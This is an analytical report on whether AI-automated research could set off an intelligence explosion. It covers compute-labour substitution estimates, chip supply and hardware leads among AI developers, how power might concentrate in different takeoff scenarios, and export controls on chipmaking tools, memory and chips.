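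Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how readily labour and compute replace each other, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 2 percent more compute per employee. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

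To see how much depends on σ, suppose AI raises research labour 1,000-fold, the compute for experiments stays the same, and both inputs have equal weight in research.

| σ | Increase in total research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for a software-only explosion in each case. Their equation for progress is the one above, with a combination of research compute and labour in place of labour alone.

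- **σ above 1:** λ must be larger than β, which is the condition that r is above 1.
- **σ equal to 1:** λ must still be larger than β after multiplying it by labour's weight in research. If that weight is one half, λ must be more than twice β. With the values that Chan and colleagues use, it is not.
- **σ below 1:** ideas must get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

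These are conditions for growth that never stops accelerating, but a σ slightly below 1 could still allow a long burst. With equal weights and a fixed supply of compute, unlimited labour would raise research effort at most 512-fold at a σ of 0.9 and 2-fold at a σ of 0.5.

### Why two measures of compute disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If the companies responded by greatly increasing compute per employee, then compute and labor are probably easy to substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu compiled 27 yearly observations, using headcounts from the data company PitchBook, salaries from financial statements and job sites, and compute prices from the cost of renting chips.

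The estimate of σ was 2.58 when compute was measured as raw computing power, so labour and compute looked like strong substitutes. It fell to −0.10 when compute was measured as the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest training run. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

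The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of an experiment rose. If calculations become ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow 100-fold, an experiment at the scale of the largest run costs ten times as much as before. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. Measured per calculation, that share grew as compute became cheaper, as happens with a substitute. Measured per experiment, it grew as compute became more expensive, which suggests that companies could not do without it.

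Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development compute and final training runs took 10 percent. The ratio's value would not affect σ if it had stayed the same over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

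The assumption is a bigger problem for the second measure. If research compute is always one third of training compute, then holding training compute constant, as that estimate does, also holds research compute constant, so only headcount can vary. The near-zero result therefore mainly reflects how the companies' hiring changed with prices, and provides little evidence about experiments.

The first measure is less robust than it looks. σ stayed well above 1 in most of the checks, but it fell to 1.49 in data from 2020 onwards, with a wide margin of error, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the 0.89 result as qualitatively similar, though by their own definition a σ below 1 makes labour and compute complements rather than substitutes.

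The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in large training runs. Better algorithms alone don't settle it. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but developers use the same savings to build a more capable leading model, and an experiment at the new scale takes as much compute as the old one did. Better prediction would help. If researchers could trust a test one thousandth the size of the full run, they could run 1,000 tests with the compute of one full run. A fixed advantage of that kind doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, but AI researchers who kept getting better at prediction could keep making progress on the same chips.

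Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales. Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that developers might find ways around two obstacles, compute-heavy experiments and long training runs.

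Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper version would be to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. No company has published such a test.

### Whether today's software loop sustains itself

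Full automation is still hypothetical. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated loop could already speed itself up without more people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score.

They assume that tripling research effort triples software efficiency, which makes r equal to 1. In past data, a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points to the index. To keep the loop at the same speed, those seven points would have to triple research effort again, so each point would have to raise it by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

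The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. At 9 percent, seven points would raise research effort 1.9-fold instead of threefold, so each round would add less than the last.

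The result is sensitive to r. If r were 1.2, the threshold would be about 13 percent a point. If r were 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, the threshold would be 8 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself if the staff's reports of their own productivity are accurate. The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year in which AI became steadily more useful. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

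Under their formulas, chips also limit the loop. One more point on the index makes a given number of AI researchers about as productive as a group 16 to 35 percent larger. The effect depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers rather than on salaries and experiments. At 35 percent, the loop sustains itself only if that share is at least half, and at 16 percent even the whole budget would fall slightly short. Companies publish almost nothing about this share, and the underlying estimate of AI productivity dates from 2023.

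A loop that crossed the threshold could fall back below it. If training a model took two steps that used equal amounts of compute, and AI could improve only one of them, the total would only halve even if that step stopped needing any compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts, with rapid gains in work that computers can easily check, such as making existing code run faster, and slower gains elsewhere. Data could also become a bottleneck. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. This affects AI research less than most fields because AI systems can test a change and measure the result.

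These papers come from a small group of researchers. Davidson co-authored five of the works discussed here, including Chan and colleagues' paper, and Whitfill and Wu both worked with Cunningham. Several of the estimates also use the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent papers would be.

### Software and hardware together

A software loop too weak to cause an explosion by itself could still contribute to one. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek in which AI automates research on both software and hardware. In the model, fast enough automation of both could in principle produce explosive growth, even if some tasks remain hard to automate. Cunningham and colleagues derive from this work the condition that growth accelerates if the strengths of the separate loops add up to more than 1.

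On their numbers, the software loop has a strength of at most 0.56, which is the 9 percent a point divided by the 15 percent threshold. Other loops would have to supply the remaining 0.44, for instance through AI revenue that pays for more compute, but nobody has reliable estimates of those loops. The sum also does not show when growth would start accelerating. If the missing 0.44 had to come from new fabs, acceleration could not start until they opened, however large the total.

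### The chips already on order

Chips ordered before a takeoff would keep arriving during it, though discussions of a software-only explosion usually hold the number of chips constant. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could be explained by a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

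That growth rate is for new chips. The total stock tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI mostly rents its chips on multi-year contracts, so new deliveries add to its fleet instead of replacing it. Chips start work some time after Nvidia books the sale.

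These figures give a rough idea of how much the stock would grow. If the stock tripled in 2025 and additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026, it will be 2.7 times as large at the end of 2026 as a year earlier. If a takeoff began then and additions kept growing at the same rate, the stock would be 6.5 times as large after two years. If additions instead stayed at their 2026 level because fabs, memory and packaging were all full, it would be 2.3 times as large. Actual growth would probably fall in between, since existing factories can increase output for a while.

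For the dispute about experiments, this means compute would be scarce but still growing. If σ is close to zero, research effort could grow only as fast as the supply of chips for experiments, so two years might increase it two to six times. AI progress would then continue at about its recent pace or more slowly, because developers' computing power has been growing even faster than the world's stock. If σ is well above 1, the new chips would matter little compared with what millions of AIs doing research could achieve with the old ones.

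### Three scenarios in their first two years

80,000 Hours describes two camps among people who study takeoff. The first, mostly people from mathematics, philosophy and computer science, expects a software explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, after which hardware becomes the main driver. The second, mostly economists, expects chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over 5 to 20 years.

Davidson and colleagues describe three scenarios that differ mainly in how far software improves before hardware takes over. In the gradual scenario, software cannot accelerate progress by itself. In the bumpy one, software improves a thousandfold and then stalls. In the rapid one, it improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI also shortens the delays in chipmaking. The paper does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

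The table shows what each would imply for effective compute, assuming that the software burst ends within the first year and using the two growth paths for chips above. The gradual scenario uses the recent tenfold annual growth.

| Scenario | After one year | After two years | New chip factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 10-fold | 100-fold | Those ordered at the start are still under construction |
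| Bumpy | 1,600 to 2,600-fold | 2,300 to 6,500-fold | Those ordered at the start are still under construction |
| Rapid | At least 1.6 million-fold | Several million-fold or more | The first ones built with the help of advanced AI may be running |

In the gradual scenario, companies would release better models at a familiar rate for the first two years, and the main sign of a takeoff would be in the order books of chipmakers and toolmakers. Even the tenfold rate may be optimistic if the supply of new chips stops growing, because more than half of the recent growth in effective compute came from hardware.

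In the bumpy scenario, effective compute would suddenly grow a thousandfold, about the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3, starting from AI that already matches human researchers. In the second year it would grow only 1.4- to 2.5-fold, more slowly than before the takeoff began. Better chip designs could raise that somewhat, since existing fabs can make them. An observer that year might conclude that AI had reached its limits, even though the fabs ordered during the initial surge were still being built.

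In the rapid scenario, software alone would improve about as much in months as effective training compute grew in the roughly four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that growth at 100,000 to a million-fold in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The scenario requires r to stay above 1 over the whole range and AI to need few extra experiments.

It also depends on how quickly chipmakers can build fabs. Suppose the software burst lasts a year and a company orders a fab halfway through. With a one-year lead time, the fab would reach full output six months after the burst ended. If AI could shorten the lead time only to two and a half years, the fab would reach full output two years after the burst, and the bumpy scenario would play out in the meantime.

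## Whether a leading developer could pull ahead on hardware

While a new fab is under construction, a developer with better AI can add computing power only by getting a larger share of the chips that existing factories make or that other companies already own. It can pay more for current output, reserve future output, finance its suppliers' new lines, or rent computing time from rivals. It can also build its own fab, but it must wait for construction to finish. Its rivals can do all of this too, and they buy from the same few suppliers.

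### How much compute each developer has

The best estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers five American developers at the end of 2025 and includes rented chips. The unit is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 processor. The last column of the table shows each estimate as a share of the computing power of all working AI chips in the world. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that total at 12 million to 16 million H100 equivalents, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips.

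| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of the world's working AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11 to 15 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10 to 13 percent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7 to 10 percent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6 to 8 percent |
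| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4 to 5 percent |

No developer was far ahead. OpenAI had about 1.1 times as much compute as DeepMind, a difference well within the margin of error, and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Probably more than half of the world's AI chips belonged to none of the five developers. Those chips ran recommendation systems, image and video models, and the language models of smaller companies.

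A leader could try to take over those chips. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that together hold a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as factories made chips.

### What a year of deliveries can change

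Suppose a leader holds 60 units of compute and a rival holds 20. Over the next year, the leader gets 45 of the 55 new units and the rival gets 10. The leader now has 105 units and the rival 30, so the leader has gone only from 3 times the rival's compute to 3.5 times, even though it took more than four-fifths of the new chips. The table shows other ways to divide the 55 units.

| Leader's share of the 55 new units | Leader | Rival | Leader's advantage |
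|---|---|---|---|
| All 55 | 115 | 20 | 5.8 times |
| 45 | 105 | 30 | 3.5 times |
| 41.25 (three-quarters) | 101.25 | 33.75 | 3 times |
| 27.5 (half) | 87.5 | 47.5 | 1.8 times |

The leader starts with three-quarters of the compute, so it must get more than three-quarters of the new chips to widen its lead. An even split of the new chips would cut the lead sharply.

A leader's installed stock protects its lead less when the total stock grows faster. The total in the example grows by 69 percent, close to the 63 percent by which the world's stock would grow in 2027 if deliveries stayed at the level expected for 2026. In 2025 the world's stock tripled. If the total in the example had also tripled, the two developers would have received 160 new units, and an even split would have cut the leader's advantage to 1.4 times. A hardware lead is therefore much easier to lose in a boom than when factories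 are full and supply has stopped growing.

OpenAI's hardware lead over Anthropic appears to have shrunk in relative terms in 2025, as both companies expanded quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 384,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and Anthropic had 209,000, a ratio of 1.8. In 2025 OpenAI added nearly 1.4 million and Anthropic nearly 1 million, which tripled the gap in chips but lowered the ratio to 1.5. The margins of error are wide, and the 2025 figure for Anthropic relies on an estimate that OpenAI gave its own investors. Reported spending on cloud computing suggests a bigger lead for OpenAI, but one that also shrank, from 2.7 times Anthropic's spending in 2024 to 2.4 times in 2025.

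Dylan Patel said in March 2026 that OpenAI had signed large compute contracts early, while Anthropic had held back for fear of bankruptcy and then had to pay more and use cloud providers it would once have avoided. By May, some forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. If the forecasts are right, OpenAI's early contracts got it cheaper compute but not a lasting lead in quantity.

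### Reserving future output

Nvidia has reserved more chip output than anyone else. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, said that Nvidia would have more than 70 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by 2027, citing SemiAnalysis's figures from memory. Dylan Patel replied that Nvidia was getting the majority of the supply, but he neither confirmed nor corrected the 70 percent.

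There is good support for Nvidia taking a majority of 3-nanometre output in 2027, but 70 percent looks high. SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86 percent of that output, a figure that covers every company's AI processors and the CPUs and networking chips that go with them (Chiam, Xie and Wang, *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, 2026). If Nvidia took 70 percent of the total, it would have more than four-fifths of AI's wafers, leaving the rest for Google, Amazon, AMD and Meta, whose AI chips use the same process.

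Nvidia secured its position by ordering earlier than Google and Amazon and by signing contracts it could not cancel. When Google later asked for more wafers, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 percent more for 2026, according to Patel. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers then rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Long-term memory contracts account for most of the latest increase. About 70 percent of the total falls due by January 2028. Micron's chief executive said in September that customers had already contracted for more than 75 percent of the next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead* (2026).

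A developer that pulled ahead in software in December 2026 would therefore find much of the chip supply for 2027 already taken. Offering Nvidia more money may not move the developer up the queue. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, said the company fills orders first come, first served and breaks ties by whose data centre is ready, according to *YouTube Research* (2026), a set of notes on an interview with him. Dwarkesh Patel thinks Nvidia also spreads its chips among many small cloud companies so that no single buyer gains too much power over it. If so, Nvidia has a commercial reason to stop a leading developer from gaining a monopoly.

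Developers can still gain from seeing demand early. In the third quarter of 2025, Google increased its TPU orders several times within six weeks, largely to supply Anthropic. Patel says Anthropic's compute team included former Google employees who saw the opportunity before Google's managers did, and that people at Google DeepMind thought the sale was insane. He calls this a narrative he pieced together from supply-chain data. If he is right, Google sold a rival chips that Google itself needed months later.

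### Buying computing time from others

Renting chips that are already running is the fastest way to get more hardware. In the same interview, Dylan Patel said that some AI developers had signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour. The chips cost about $1.40 an hour to buy and run over five years. Developers can rent these chips only when older, shorter contracts expire, and most of the market is under longer contracts. At the cloud company CoreWeave, more than 98 percent of the compute is under contracts of over three years.

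By May 2026 Anthropic had also agreed to rent data centre capacity from a competitor, Musk's AI company. It would take all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that this is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025.

A transfer between rivals changes the ratio of their compute more than a delivery of new chips, because one side gains what the other loses. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. Moving 300,000 H100 equivalents from SpaceXAI to Anthropic would have raised that to 4.7 times. In the example where the leader has 60 units and its rival has 20, renting half of the rival's chips would give the leader a sevenfold advantage, more than it could get by taking every new chip for a year.

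But the rival has to agree. SpaceXAI was already planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, so it could lease out an older site and keep growing. A developer that thought it was in a close race would have less reason to lease out its compute. The larger pool is the compute outside the five big developers. If OpenAI could take over all of that compute, it would have roughly four to seven times as much as it had at the end of 2025, but it would have to outbid thousands of other users and wait for many of their contracts to end.

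### Paying suppliers to expand

Large technology companies have offered to invest in dedicated production lines at SK Hynix and to pay for its EUV tools. The company is wary because it has plenty of cash and fears that such deals would tie it to particular buyers and force it to charge them less, according to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026). One person familiar with the offers said that free capacity was "essentially zero", whatever a customer proposed.

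SK Hynix is expanding anyway, with plans to spend about $710 billion at three South Korean sites over the coming decades. It has brought forward its schedule for the Yongin complex by 12 years, but warned that even this would not meet the demand it expects from AI (Wang 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). In September it was reportedly discussing memory production in the United States with Intel, possibly through a joint venture with large data-centre operators (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix reportedly discussing US memory chip manufacturing with Intel*).

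Customers have had more success with suppliers that need the money or can expand quickly. Nvidia has made agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and is investing billions more at another, SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Kinsus, which makes the boards that chip packages sit on, will more than triple the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia. These deals help with the steps that are quickest to expand, but they do not speed up the building of new logic or memory fabs.

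Suppliers now give developers some financial support. Nvidia has guaranteed OpenAI's 20-year leases on nine data-centre buildings in Ohio, which will hold about 4.25 gigawatts of equipment, almost all of it Nvidia's. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026) reports that Nvidia could owe as much as $105 billion if OpenAI stopped paying. *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the industry is also discussing whether memory makers should support their AI customers financially. A developer that needs its chip supplier's credit is poorly placed to buy up that supplier's output.

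### Building a fab of its own

SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, is building Terafab with Tesla. Construction of the first phase began in Grimes County, Texas, in October 2026, at a planned cost of $16.8 billion, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*. The whole complex could cost $55 billion to $119 billion. Musk hopes to have a working test chip from a research facility in Austin by May or June 2027 and volume production in the third or fourth quarter of 2028. He called these dates "very aggressive" and said they were highly uncertain, according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*.

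SpaceX filed its application with the county in May 2026. If Terafab took the 38 months that Exyte gives for an American fab, it could not start production until July 2029, 7 to 12 months after Musk's target for volume production. Terafab also has to develop a manufacturing process or get one from a partner. Intel has joined the project, but its contribution is unclear. TSMC wanted to run any joint fab itself, and Musk has since said that Terafab will run its own. When an analyst asked whether SpaceX had ordered any EUV tools, Musk thanked ASML for speeding up deliveries but did not answer.

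A single fab could still matter a great deal once it was running. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest chips takes about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers. A fab the size of TSMC's second one in Kumamoto, with 15,000 wafers a month, could therefore make enough processors each year for about 3.3 gigawatts. OpenAI's entire fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. But each gigawatt also needs about 170,000 memory wafers, about three times the number of logic wafers, and the fab's owner would have to get those too. Musk plans to make memory at Terafab as well as processors.

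The project's final goal is one terawatt of computing power a year. At 3.5 EUV tools per gigawatt, that would take 3,500 tools, about ten times as many as all chipmakers will own at the end of 2026.

### Software as the faster way to widen a lead

If the leader with 60 units doubled its software efficiency and its rival did not, its effective compute would rise from 3 to 6 times its rival's. Buying every new chip for a year would instead raise it to 5.8 times.

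Software improvements have recently doubled training efficiency every 4.5 months, so a 4.5-month lead gives a developer that twofold edge. If AI made software research ten times as fast, the same lead would amount to ten doublings, or about a thousandfold edge.

Software leads can also disappear faster than hardware leads, because rivals can copy methods or train their own models on a leader's output. Patel expects copying to get harder as companies sell finished work and hide the reasoning behind it. That would help a leader keep its advantage without new chips.

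A developer can also move its own chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for each in 2025, so it could have about doubled its research compute within days. But it would have lost the revenue that pays for the chips, and its rivals could have moved their own chips to research too.

The delay in building fabs could protect developers that already have chips. Most of the next year's output is already under contract, so a newcomer with a brilliant algorithm can't buy a large fleet, while the leader keeps its long leases. The delay could also stop a leader from turning better software into a hardware monopoly, because its rivals keep their leases too, and even its best offer to SK Hynix or TSMC may get it no extra supply for years.

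If chip supply grows slowly during the first year or two of a takeoff, developers' relative shares of hardware would change little, and whether one pulled ahead would depend on software. The main exception is a transfer of existing chips through a lease like Anthropic's, a merger, or a government order, which could create a large hardware lead within weeks. A regulator worried about concentration should therefore watch who rents and buys existing data centres at least as closely as who orders fabs.

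### Who gains power in each type of explosion

Davidson and colleagues argue that the type of intelligence explosion affects which companies and countries gain power.

| Type | Who controls it | Countries most likely involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | United States | Potentially very high |
| AI-technology | The same owners, with indirect influence for the chip supply chain | United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands | More distributed |
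| Full-stack | The same owners, the chip supply chain, and much of industry, including mining, construction and energy | The above, plus China, the Gulf states and many others | Broadly distributed |

In a software explosion, the developer with the most chips and the best algorithms would reach advanced abilities first and might pull far ahead. The evidence for American dominance is strong. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than each of the largest American cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

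It is less clear which American companies would be in control, because the companies that own the chips often don't own the algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of theirs. Long leases would protect the two developers during a short explosion. In a longer one, they would have to renew their leases with companies that also compete with them, such as Google. Both reportedly want to own more of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

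Davidson and colleagues expect the companies that make chips and chipmaking tools to gain influence in an AI-technology explosion. Some already have it. Chiam and colleagues describe TSMC as a "kingmaker" among customers who compete for its 3-nanometre wafers, and SK Hynix is in a strong enough position to hesitate over money from some of the world's richest companies.

The full-stack explosion might favour China and Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia, because they can expand industry quickly. Davidson and colleagues cite these countries' industrial base and permissive regulation, and suggest that authoritarian countries may have an advantage over democracies.

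For chip factories, the regulatory part of this argument looks weak. At TSMC's latest site in Tainan, land and permits took less than one year out of roughly four. Taiwan, a democracy, has some of the fastest fab builders in the world. In Texas, SpaceX started construction five months after applying to the county. The county exempted the project from property tax despite outrage over the plans at a public hearing, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). Looser rules might matter more for mines and power plants, which a full-stack explosion would also need in large numbers.

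China's industrial base gives it a stronger case for catching up on AI hardware than the Gulf states have. Patel notes that many of the circuit boards in Nvidia's systems already come from China, and he thinks China could catch up dramatically if AI develops slowly enough. How soon it could make its own advanced chips is a separate question. The Gulf states have energy, money and quick approvals, but these do not replace trained builders and thousands of specialised suppliers.

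The argument also assumes that these countries would have AI good enough to run the new factories. If software had already improved a millionfold in the United States, American companies would control the AI that designs the robots and could decide who gets it. China's chances are better in the gradual scenario, in which the physical build-out begins before anyone has such a lead.

Growth in the chip stock would also help latecomers. If robots and new fabs increased the world's compute tenfold, today's chips would make up a tenth of the total, and their owners' advantage would depend on their share of the new production.

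## Which points in the chip supply can be controlled, and when each control takes effect

Governments can restrict the machines that make chips, the chips themselves, or the use of data centres where chips already run. Limits on data centres can change a developer's computing power within weeks, while a ban on machines takes years to have that effect. A takeoff might be over before a slow control had any effect, unless a government had imposed it well in advance.

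### Four properties of compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and 17 co-authors made the first full case for governing AI through its hardware, though they credit T. Hwang with drawing attention to the subject in 2018. They argue that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people because of four properties.

Compute is detectable because a leading model needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power. In 2023 the world had only about 140 data centres drawing more than 100 megawatts, the class used to train GPT-4. Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can cut off other users, if necessary by unplugging it. The US government tried and failed to exert similar control over the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and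 look up their speed. A few firms dominate the supply chain, which is slow to expand.

By their own judgement, Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and no other input above medium on any. They also point out weaknesses. Owners could hide a data centre underground or inside a factory, though nobody is known to have done this with an AI supercomputer. Finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so chips too small or scattered to regulate can do more every year.

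Two of the properties look weaker in light of later events. Companies can rent chips that they are not allowed to buy, so controlling where chips go does not control who uses them. The supply chain has also proved less exclusive than it looked. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that some experts thought chipmakers could manage without EUV, though much less efficiently, and Chinese chipmakers now do so.

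### Chipmaking tools

The Netherlands has the most control over tools because ASML is Dutch, but it has often acted under American pressure. In 2019 the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV tool to China at the last minute, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML says it has never shipped an EUV tool to China (eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026)). In 2023 the Dutch extended the ban to the best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that prints coarser patterns.

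Chinese fabs own at least 340 of the DUV tools that remain legal, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses such machines to make AI processors for Huawei by exposing each wafer several times. Only about 40 percent of the chips work, compared with the usual 80 percent.

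The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover most of the remaining DUV tools. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan a deadline to adopt matching rules. In October IO+ reported a deadline of 150 days, and Hindustan Times later reported eight months. If the allies missed the deadline, Washington could claim jurisdiction over foreign machines that contain American technology. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, in early December 2026 the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to include the bill and two other chip bills in the annual defence package. Congress has passed that package every year for half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

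A ban on new tools reduces future chip output. If a chipmaker loses a tool that was about to arrive, it loses the chips that the tool would have begun to supply 15 to 23 months later, after 9 to 17 months of qualification and 24 weeks of manufacturing and packaging. An EUV tool that the chipmaker had not yet ordered would have taken more than a year longer to arrive.

The first losses would also be modest. Chinese fabs have added nearly 60 DUV tools a year since 2023. If all sales stopped, their fleet would be about 14 percent smaller after one year than with continued sales. Many of those tools make older chips for cars and household electronics. Hindustan Times opposes the bill partly for that reason, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips.

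A different provision of the MATCH Act would work faster by stopping ASML from maintaining tools that Chinese fabs already own. Output could then fall as machines broke down, at a rate that depends on stocks of spare parts and the skill of Chinese repair crews. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein expects a Chinese toolmaker to take over the machines, and thinks it could hire ASML's local staff and take the tools apart to study them.

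### High-bandwidth memory

South Korea and the United States can control the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because all three HBM makers are based there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted sales to China in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the rule brought HBM under control along with advanced chips.

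Chinese buyers stocked up on memory before the new controls closed almost the whole Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped them about 7 million memory stacks, worth $1.4 billion, in December 2024 alone. At $12 to $15 a gigabyte, that is enough for roughly 325,000 to 405,000 chips with as much memory as Nvidia's B300.

Memory is added during packaging, so a chipmaker with no memory in reserve would lose output within about two months of a ban. A chipmaker that anticipated the ban could stockpile memory and delay the loss until the stockpile ran out.

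### Finished chips

The US government can restrict finished AI chips because American companies design the leading ones. It also claims authority over many chips made abroad with American technology, under the foreign direct product rule.

In January 2026 the United States loosened its policy on chip exports to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, and sales to China may not exceed half of sales in the United States. The H200 is the most advanced chip Nvidia may sell in China, but the company has stopped selling it there. Less advanced chips still brought in $2.4 billion from the region in the three months to October, about 2 percent of Nvidia's revenue.

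In November BIS tightened the rules for countries that smugglers might use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists new licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates. The AI Overwatch Act, another bill in the defence package, would give Congress more say over chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

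A ban on finished chips stops deliveries within days, but buyers keep the chips they have. If a country's stock would otherwise have tripled in a year, a complete ban would leave it with 24 percent less compute than expected after three months, 42 percent less after six, and 67 percent less after a year. Smuggling would reduce these shortfalls.

### Foundries and packaging plants

TSMC's dominance gives Taiwan great influence over who gets chips, but American rules also apply to the company's work. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that an advanced logic chip is meant for a data centre and needs a licence, unless the chipmaker can show otherwise. BIS (2026) describes three ways to overcome this presumption, based on whether the agency has approved the chip's designer, whether it has approved the packaging company, and whether the designer meets certain criteria.

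The November rule narrowed these routes. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers based outside Taiwan and the countries on two BIS lists of trusted countries, including Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved individually.

If TSMC refuses a new wafer order, the customer's chip deliveries fall about 24 weeks later. If it refuses to package wafers it has already made, deliveries fall after about eight weeks. Both controls affect the flow of chips.

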